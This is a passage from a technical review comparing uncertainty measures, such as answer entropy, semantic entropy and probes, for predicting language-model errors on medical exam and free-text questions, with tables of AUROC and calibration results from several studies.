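| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 69.9% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
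| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.2% | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Six of the ten models have good AUROCs, at 0.85 or higher, but a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, gets more than half of the questions wrong, yet its entropy predicts errors about as well as that of models twenty times its size. At a temperature of 0.6, it had the highest AUROC of all the models, significantly higher than that of s1.1-32B. One likely reason is that a weak model makes many of its mistakes on questions where it lacks the relevant knowledge and its sampled answers vary widely. A strong model gets those questions right, and in a larger share of its remaining mistakes, its samples mostly agree on a wrong answer.

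Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration either. DeepSeek-R1-70B has the highest AUROC in the table and also the largest calibration error. Testoni and Calixto could not explain why its accuracy and calibration were better at 0.6.

Calibration figures for entropy also depend on how researchers convert it into a confidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one, using 20 samples for most of its models. It counts an unreadable reply as a fifth possible answer to a four-option question, so the maximum is 2.32 bits. A 7-2-1-0 split gets a confidence of 0.50, although the leading answer has 70% of the votes. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the vote share is perfectly calibrated and the rescaled entropy is 20 points too low. Rescaling doesn't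 change entropy's AUROC, because it keeps the questions in the same order. Vote share can order them differently, so its AUROC may differ.

### Differences between specialties and question types

Results on the 1,810 questions varied considerably by specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best calibration in about half of the specialties. In pediatrics it was the most accurate, at about 89%, but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which got about 85% right. OpenBioLLM-70B, one of the two biomedical models, did well in biomedical engineering but fell behind in cardiology and infectious diseases.

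Testoni and Calixto also tested answer entropy on three OpenAI models. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.95 in clinical psychology. These gaps are weak evidence of real differences between the specialties. GPT-4.1 got about 90% of the 145 gastroenterology questions right, leaving about 14 errors. With so few errors, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.90 for the gastroenterology AUROC. Clinical psychology had only six or seven errors.

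In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 scored 31%, against at least 87% in every other specialty, and its AUROC was 0.50. The ten open models scored between 27% and 35%. Because such different models all scored near chance, the questions or the answer key may be faulty, and no uncertainty score can predict disagreement with a faulty key. The published calibration figures for GPT-4.1 also look wrong. The reported average of its calibration error and its Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) is 0.016 for this specialty, but a model that is wrong 69% of the time, with a score unrelated to its errors, should have an average above 0.1.

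The differences between question types matter more for search. Testoni and Calixto used a language model to sort the questions into diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other, and its labels matched a human's on 94 of 100 questions. Definitions were the easiest, with accuracies of 65% to 87%, and procedures were among the hardest, at 44% to 72%. Entropy separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types. OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on procedures, yet its calibration and discrimination were the worst there. High entropy would therefore be least reliable as a signal to search on some of the questions that models most often get wrong.

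The same votes can also produce a short list of answers instead of a score. In this method, called conformal prediction, researchers take questions with known answers and find the vote share that would have kept the right option on the list 90% of the time. For a new question, the list contains every option that reaches this share. If the cut-off is 35% and 20 samples split 11-8-1-0, two options stay on the list. Testoni and Calixto tried this with three models on the common specialties:

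| Model | Lists containing the right answer | Average options per list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the 90% target in every specialty and question type reported, even though its entropy separates correct from incorrect answers well. Its lists were too short, and a cut-off chosen on one set of questions did not work on the next. A search threshold tuned on old exam questions could fail in the same way.

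### A cheaper score from reasoning traces

Ten samples cost ten times as much as one, and the cost is highest for models that write pages of reasoning. Testoni and Calixto therefore looked for signs of doubt in a single reasoning trace, or chain of thought. They counted its tokens, the questions the model posed to itself and the occurrences of the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind. A linear regression learned from 40% of the questions how these counts relate to correct answers, and they tested it on the other 60%. For the common specialties, the results were:

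| Score | Answers generated | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | Calibration error, DeepSeek-R1-70B | Calibration error, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Trace features | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Total probability of the answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |

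For DeepSeek, the trace features close most of the gap between the single-pass scores and entropy. For s1.1, their AUROC is no better than that of the answer's total probability and 0.09 below that of entropy, so Testoni and Calixto's claim that the method closely matches entropy is overstated for that model.

The regression is better calibrated than entropy for both models, but it had the advantage of being fitted to hundreds of questions with known answers, while entropy used none. Anyone with a similar set of questions could also use them to recalibrate entropy.

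In the regressions, longer traces are associated with more errors in both models, but the word "Wait" is associated with errors in DeepSeek and with correct answers in s1.1. This suggests that each model would need its own regression, and perhaps a new one after every update. In the less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek but brought little improvement for s1.1.

### Probabilities from a single pass

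*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested answer-token entropy on 2,522 US licensing exam questions from MedQA. The study asked nine models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, at a temperature of zero, and recorded the probability of each option letter. Each model answered only once, without reasoning first, so the study did not measure entropy over sampled answers.

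Answer-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The probability of the chosen letter alone gave the same figures, so including the probabilities of the other letters did not measurably improve prediction. The models' stated confidence was a much worse predictor, with AUROCs ranging from 0.51 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 typically gave its confidence as 100%.

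Perplexity, a score based on the probability of the whole reply, predicted errors less well than the probability of the answer letter, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-70B. This supports the suspicion that Testoni and Calixto's single-pass scores did badly partly because they covered too much text. In their study, the same model had an AUROC of 0.87 with ten shuffled samples, so sampling may add only a few hundredths over the letter's probability from a single pass. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.81 against 0.73. The two studies used different questions, so these comparisons are rough.

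Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on exams from mainland China, Taiwan, France and India. The letter's probability predicted correct answers better than stated confidence on every exam, but it was a much weaker predictor for two small models on the exam from mainland China. Its score fell from 0.71 on the US questions to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, and from 0.73 to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that the small models had seen too little Chinese text in training. Within the US exam, results were similar for questions on basic science and clinical practice.

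Discrimination improved with accuracy across their nine models, which doesn't fit well with the tiny Llama's strong result in Testoni and Calixto's study. Shuffling the answer options may explain the difference. A weak model can put a high probability on one letter regardless of the answer it labels, and a single pass can't reveal this.

In the most recent study, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on the 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026. Like the models of Yang and colleagues, these return option probabilities without writing any text. The probability of the chosen option predicted whether the choice was right with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90.

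The same probability threshold gave very different error rates for different models. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, a model called JEV was wrong on 15 of 877 (1.7%), while Solar Decide Flash was wrong on 96 of 752 (12.8%). Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to set it separately for each model.

Freyer and colleagues also asked every decision model each question three times. Four of the models never changed an answer, so their answer entropy over the three runs is zero on every question and cannot predict errors. Yet one of them, Decider V1.1 27B, had the best AUROC of all the models, calculated from its option probabilities. Models that write out their answers were more accurate, up to 96.9%, but they answered each question only once, so the study has no answer entropy for them.

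### Small models that repeat their mistakes

Small models often give the same wrong answer consistently. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the five-option version of the MedQA test questions. Each model answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures, with the options always in the same order. An answer counted as consistent if at least nine of the ten replies agreed, which corresponds to an entropy of at most 0.47 bits. The table gives shares of all questions, and some rows don't sum to 100% because of rounding.

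| Model | Temperature | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Split, right | Split, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 0.3 | 71% | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 66% | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 47% | 13% | 25% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.3 | 23% | 54% | 10% | 11% |

The most accurate model, medllama3-v20, gave consistent answers to almost every question, including nearly all the ones it got wrong. A system that searched only when the model's sampled answers disagreed would search on 4% of the exam questions, and those would include about one in thirteen of the model's errors.

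A higher temperature exposes more errors but also splits the votes on more right answers. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B cut consistent errors from 23% to 13% of all questions and raised the share of right answers with split votes from 7% to 25%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, agreement was, if anything, a sign of lower accuracy, since its consistent answers were right 29% of the time, compared with 32% over all its replies.

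Some of the study's worst results may be artifacts. An old model, llama1-7b, answered about a fifth of the questions consistently and got none of those right. Random guessing among five options would get 20% right, so it seems more likely that many of its replies contained no readable letter and were counted as identical wrong answers.

Testoni and Calixto also tested Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, and its entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 at a temperature of 1.0. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues at the same temperature, flagging split answers catches 55% of the model's errors but also flags 32% of its right answers, which gives an AUROC of only about 0.61. Some of the gap comes from using a single cut-off instead of the full score, and some may come from the different questions. Shuffling may also contribute, because Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options and Pinhanez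 and colleagues did not. Neither study tested the same model with and without shuffling, but if it accounts for much of the gap, it would be an easy way to improve any system that relies on sampled answers.

Larger models are even more consistent. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B answered 98% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, and 18% of all its answers were both consistent and wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues did not run models of this size on MedQA.

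### Letting the model decline

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an option to abstain to 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They also made versions in which another model had removed the most important clue. They measured uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal prediction set, which they built from the option probabilities of a single pass, not from the entropy of sampled answers. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release the token probabilities, which scores based on sampled answers don't require.

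For most models, accuracy was lower when lists were longer. Removing the key clue, however, increased uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain did. Model size, worked examples in the prompt and chain of thought had little effect on how often models abstained. Letting Qwen models reason at length made them abstain slightly less often.

In a check with human annotators, abstaining was right on 38 of 49 questions that lacked a clue. Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and conclude that the model rarely abstains without need. But abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 78%, because abstaining was right on 78% of the questions. The counts are small, but they provide no evidence that these models could tell when they lacked the information to answer.

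### From AUROC to errors caught

All of these AUROCs depend on the mix of questions. A test with many very easy and many very hard questions makes any uncertainty score look good, because the score only has to separate the two groups. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, left out the easy group. He gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four specialist roles, such as cardiologist and neurologist, and kept only questions on which the four disagreed. Four ways of scoring confidence had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.63 on the larger MedQA sample (250 questions) and between 0.44 and 0.59 on the MedMCQA samples. The selection of questions may not be the only cause of these low AUROCs, because the model was small and none of the scores was answer entropy.

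The way MedXpertQA was filtered may also help explain why the entropy signal collapses there. Question wording matters too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that models are overconfident on trick questions, whether confidence is measured by entropy or agreement.

Even on a fixed set of questions, an AUROC doesn't say how many errors a system would catch. That depends on the threshold and on how many errors there are. Bentegeac and colleagues give enough detail for GPT-4o to work this out. The model got 89% of the questions right. At the threshold they chose, 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones had a letter probability high enough to pass. The system flags the rest. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

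| GPT-4o, AUROC 0.87 | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 703 | 14 | 717 |
| Flagged | 187 | 96 | 283 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The flag catches 96 of 110 errors, or 87%, and 98% of the answers it doesn't flag are correct. But it also flags 187 correct answers, about two for every error caught. It would probably perform slightly worse in practice, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold on the same questions they used to measure its performance.

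For GPT-3.5, which had an AUROC of only 0.70 and an accuracy of 60%, the same calculation gives 251 wrong answers among 455 flagged ones. More than half of its flagged answers are wrong, compared with a third for GPT-4o, because it makes so many more mistakes. As models improve, the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls. Suppose a model with the 96.9% accuracy of the best one tested by Freyer and colleagues had a score that predicted errors as well as GPT-4o's. It would make 31 errors in 1,000 questions, and the score would flag 27 of them along with 203 right answers, more than seven for each error.

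If GPT-4o searched only on flagged questions, it would search 283 times. It could correct up to 96 errors, but it could also change any of 187 right answers to wrong ones, and it would not search on the 14 other questions it got wrong. AUROC does not measure how often the search would find the missing fact or how often the model would then use it, and the number of errors corrected depends on both.

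## Studies of prediction on free-text answers

Researchers have also tested entropy on answers that models write in their own words, because doctors treating real patients don't have a list of four options. These answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model may be asked to name the drug that prevents seizures in severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. If it is sampled three times, it may write "magnesium sulfate", "MgSO4" and "she should receive magnesium sulphate". A program that counts distinct strings would find three answers and a high entropy, although all three mean the same thing. The problem is worse with full sentences, which almost never match word for word.

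Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before counting them, so different wordings of the same answer count as one. On medical questions, its AUROC has ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She has severe pre-eclampsia" entails "she has pre-eclampsia", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go in separate groups. A program takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. To check entailment, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for single sentences and DeBERTa,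 a much smaller language model trained for this task, for claims from longer texts.

There are two ways to weight the groups. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. The other version uses the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigned to each sampled answer $s$. It adds these up within each group $C_i$ and divides by the total:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

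The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. To avoid penalizing long answers, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium sulfate | 0.40 | A |
| MgSO4 | 0.12 | A |
| She should receive magnesium sulphate | 0.08 | A |
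| Diazepam | 0.15 | B |
| Phenytoin | 0.05 | C |

The five answers, when counted as strings, have an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples. The discrete version counts the answers in each group, and the 3-1-1 split gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. Adding the answers' probabilities instead gives group totals of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, or 75%, 19% and 6% of their sum. The entropy then falls to 1.01 bits because the model gave little probability to the two drugs outside the largest group.

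The grouping can fail when answers differ in how detailed they are. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year and others the exact date, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. In medicine, whether such a difference matters depends on the question. "A beta blocker" and "propranolol" may both be acceptable if the question asks how to treat a patient's tremor, but only "propranolol" is acceptable if it asks for a specific drug.

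### Thirty tests on general and biomedical questions

In their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, questions from Google searches, school arithmetic and the life sciences (BioASQ). For each question, a model wrote ten one-sentence answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1. GPT-4 judged whether the answer written at 0.1 was right by comparing it with the reference answer.

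Averaged over the 30 pairings, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed from the probabilities of the texts without grouping them reached 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, after showing it the alternatives, reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version performed about as well.

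Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random draw. They exclude errors that a model repeats because of wrong training data, systematically bad reasoning, or training that rewarded misleading answers. Since the AUROC covers errors of every kind, they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is reasonable as a statement about the method, but a doctor needs to catch all errors, and 0.790 is the relevant figure for that purpose.

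They also adapted the method to whole paragraphs, where two samples may differ simply because they cover different topics. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the team extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three more times. The average entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The same method could be used to check a long clinical answer, but it would require 18 extra answers per claim.

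The models in the 30 pairings date from 2023. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tested on trivia and Google searches. Semantic entropy was noticeably better than the model's stated confidence at picking answers to withhold.

### An obstetrics and gynaecology exam

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested the method on questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The team rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require short answers. GPT-4o classified 1,080 of them as testing factual knowledge and 590 as testing clinical reasoning.

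GPT-4o answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1. The study compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens in its own answer. The table shows accuracy for the largest group of answers, followed by the AUROC of each score.

| Questions | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Discrete version | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
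| Part One, mostly factual | 58% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Part Two, mostly reasoning | 43% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, at a temperature of 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy predicts errors better than perplexity in every row. The discrete version does nearly as well at a temperature of 1 but falls further behind at 0.2, where repeated answers agree more often, so counts alone provide less information.

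The marking may make entropy look like a slightly better predictor of error than it is. GPT-4o both grouped the answers and compared them with the reference. If it fails to recognize a paraphrase, it can split a group, which raises the entropy, and also mark a correct answer wrong. The study also counted a question as wrong whenever two groups tied for the largest, and in the discrete version a tie means the entropy is at least 1 bit. The bias from ties is probably small, because accuracy was almost the same, at 51%, when the team marked the answer with the lowest perplexity instead.

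Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Only 30% had a fully correct grouping, in which answers share a group exactly when they share a meaning. Yet when the specialists judged which answers were right, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that automatic marking understates how well semantic entropy works.

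The published percentages make that conclusion doubtful. They imply that the specialists accepted the largest group's answer on only about 22 of the 105 questions, and that 19 of these were among the 21 questions where all ten answers formed a single group. Even by GPT-4o's own marking, accuracy on this sample was roughly 30%, far below the 50% on the full exam, and a random sample of this size would rarely differ so much. The ratings also conflict on the 21 single-group questions. The answer with the lowest perplexity must belong to the only group, but the specialists accepted that answer 12 times and the group 19 times. The AUROC of 0.76 from the full exam is therefore a better guide than 0.97.

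### Questions about medical images

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about radiology images 15 times. People checked all the answers. The study withheld answers whose entropy exceeded 0.3, which is about 1 bit because the entropy was calculated with base-10 logarithms.

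| Model | Accuracy on all 706 | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 | 63.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from dropping the hardest type of question. The larger of the two datasets has 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o got 82% of the scan types right but only 14% of the abnormalities, and the threshold removed 114 of the 125 abnormality questions. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, the new mix of question types would have raised overall accuracy from 59% to 73%. It actually rose to 79%, so the change in mix explains about two-thirds of the gain.

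Radiologists usually look at a scan to find abnormalities. GPT-4.1 correctly answered three of the 31 abnormality questions that fell below the threshold.

### Two-phase verification and word-sequence entropy

Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) found semantic entropy much weaker on medical questions. *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* reports their tests of Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. These questions have fixed answers (an option, or yes, no or maybe), so this is only partly a test of free text. The average AUROC was 0.533. On MedQA it was 0.515 for the smaller model and 0.490 for the larger one, which is no better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that training data contain too little specialist medicine, so the models give made-up but consistent answers.

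Their alternative, two-phase verification, checks the model's explanation instead of resampling its answer:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. For each step, it writes a question that tests the step's factual claim.
3. It answers that question twice, first without seeing the claim and then with the claim in the prompt.
4. DeBERTa tests whether the two answers entail each other.

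The uncertainty score is the share of steps on which the two answers disagree. In one example, the explanation links ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, to iron overload, and the test question is which condition these cells indicate. If the model names a different condition when it isn't given the claim, the step counts as inconsistent.

Two-phase verification had an average AUROC of 0.586 and was the best of seven methods in three of the six pairings of model and dataset. Its highest score was 0.646, for the larger model on MedQA. The method improves on semantic entropy but is still a weak signal. It also takes a lot of computation, because an explanation with six steps requires six test questions and twelve answers. Wu and colleagues tried to improve the answers to the test questions by retrieving passages from Wikipedia, but the passages were often barely relevant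 and didn't supply the missing knowledge.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, kept the sampling but changed the weight of each word. In a sentence such as "mother-to-child transmission causes most HIV infections in children", a few words carry the answer, while doubt about the wording of the rest also adds to the uncertainty. Their method removes each word $w$ in turn from an answer $s$ and measures how similar the text remains. It then multiplies the word's own uncertainty by the change in meaning:

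$$U(s) = \sum_{w \in s} \big(1 - \text{sim}(s,\, s \setminus w)\big)\,\big(-\log p(w)\big)$$

The method uses no medical dictionary, so a keyword is any word whose removal changes the meaning. A second adjustment lowers the uncertainty of answers that resemble the other samples. With $p'_i = e^{-U(s_i)}$ and $S_{li}$ for the similarity of answers $l$ and $i$, the final score over $K$ samples is

$$\text{WSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log\Big(p'_i + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{l \ne i} S_{li}\, p'_l\Big)$$

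where the constant $d$ controls how much the resemblance counts. Unlike semantic entropy, this needs no firm boundary between groups, so two answers can be partly alike.

On five sets of medical questions and seven models with 7 billion parameters each, word-sequence entropy had an average AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.585 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC was higher on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.05. The comparison may slightly favor word-sequence entropy, because similar language models weighted the words and marked the answers.

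### Why the results differ

These studies also differ in their models, sampling and marking, so their contrasting results may not be due to medicine alone. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these influences. It tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended questions that other researchers had adapted from MedQA and MedMCQA. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.70, ranging from 0.65 for Qwen to 0.77 for Ministral. For the same models, the average was 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.83 on trivia.

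| Study | Models | Samples and temperature | How answers were marked | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six, 7–70 billion parameters | 10 at 1.0 | GPT-4 compares with reference | 0.79 |
| Penny-Dimri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 at 1.0 | GPT-4o tests entailment | 0.76 |
| Phillips and colleagues, exam questions | Four, 3–8 billion | 10 at 1.0 | Language model compares with reference | 0.70 |
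| Wang and colleagues | Seven, 7 billion | 5 at 0.5 | Text similarity above 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Wu and colleagues | Two, 7 and 13 billion | 5 at 0.5 | Fixed answers | 0.53 |

The type of question matters, since semantic entropy did worse on exam questions than on trivia in the same four models. Wang and colleagues found a similar spread with a single set of models, from 0.51 on MedMCQA to 0.69 on questions about COVID-19. But subject matter can't explain all the variation, because Phillips and colleagues also used questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and got higher scores with newer models. Their average was 0.70, while the older models used by Wang and colleagues averaged 0.54 on MedQA and 0.51 on MedMCQA.

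Differences in sampling probably explain part of that gap. Both low averages come from five samples at a temperature of 0.5, while all three higher ones come from ten samples at 1.0. In the obstetrics study, lowering the temperature to 0.2 and changing nothing else reduced the score for semantic entropy by 0.05 and for the discrete version by 0.08.

Marking by text similarity is another likely cause. Suppose the reference answer is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and the model writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D". The two share three of four words in the same order, which gives a score of 0.75 on ROUGE-L, one of the two similarity measures Wang and colleagues used. This passes their threshold, so the wrong answer counts as right. If semantic entropy is high on such a question, it lowers the AUROC even though the answer is wrong.

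In the study by Wu and colleagues, lucky guesses may have limited the AUROC that any uncertainty measure could reach. The smaller Llama 2 model got 30% of the MedQA questions right. If it knew some answers and picked at random from four options on the rest, it knew about 7% and guessed another 23% correctly. No measure of the model's uncertainty can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly identified the known answers would have an AUROC of only 0.61. The limit isn't strict, because models don't always guess evenly. In the multiple-choice tests of Testoni and Calixto, Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.87, where the same reasoning would allow only 0.77. Random guesses are rarely right in free text, which may be why semantic entropy still worked moderately well for Phillips and colleagues, although their models got only 17% to 23% of the exam questions right.

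None of these studies varies each factor separately, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. Results on other material vary just as widely. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 on the paper's own benchmark, while the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825.

A moderate AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Phillips and colleagues used some of their questions to choose thresholds that should have kept the error rate among answered questions at a target between 5% and 30%. The actual rate missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points on new trivia questions and 41 points on the exam questions. The exam figure is high partly because the study entered a model's full error rate, around 80%, if the model answered nothing at any of the targets.

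### Cost and single-pass probes

Semantic entropy requires compute to group the answers as well as to sample them. If ten answers all mean the same, the program makes nine comparisons, each in two directions, for 18 entailment tests. If all ten differ, it makes 45 comparisons and 90 tests, so the most uncertain questions need the most tests. A small model such as DeBERTa can run these tests with little compute. When the answers follow long chains of thought, generating them is likely to take far more compute than comparing them.

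Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to estimate semantic entropy without sampling several answers to each new question. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model (here a logistic regression), to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low from a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They labeled each training question by sampling ten answers and measuring their semantic entropy, which requires no answer key. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the language model and can make its estimate before the model writes the first word of its answer.

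The probes identified questions with high semantic entropy at AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest values, for a small Llama 2 model on BioASQ, probably arose because the probe recognized yes-or-no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they leave little room for different answers, so a probe could score well just by recognizing them.

In an experiment directly relevant to retrieval, Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages. So entropy can indicate that a passage has helped, at least when the passage is certain to contain the answer.

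The probes predicted errors on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, with AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher. They did less well than semantic entropy from ten samples. Phillips and colleagues found a small gap between the two on BioASQ (0.72 against 0.76), but the gap was larger on the medical exam questions (0.61 against 0.70). For Ministral, the probe fell to 0.54 on the exam questions, close to chance, while sampling reached 0.77. A probe trained on correct answers did somewhat better on the exam questions, averaging 0.66, but adding it to sampled semantic entropy did not improve prediction there.

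## Confident errors and faulty questions

Answer entropy can mislead in two ways. A model may give the same wrong answer in every sample, so its entropy is zero when it should be high. Or the samples may disagree because the question is faulty, for instance if it refers to a missing X-ray, and then high entropy is a poor measure of what the model knows.

| | Answer marked right | Answer marked wrong |
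|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | The model knows the answer | The model repeats a mistake, or the answer key is wrong |
| **High entropy** | The vote lands on the right option despite real doubt | The model lacks knowledge, or the question lacks information |

A system that searches only when entropy is high skips every question in the top right cell. It also searches on some questions where searching can't help, because they depend on a missing X-ray that isn't on any website.

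### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested repeated mistakes separately. They asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models trivia and science questions, collecting one answer per question with greedy decoding and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both kinds of question.

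| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples agree on an error, its entropy is zero, no right answer can score lower, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, so the scoring must have used other samples or a slightly different calculation. The other rows are more informative because token probabilities could in principle differ between two unanimous answers, yet they also did little better than chance on repeated errors.

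Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This matters because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. If a share $s$ of them are repeated errors, then

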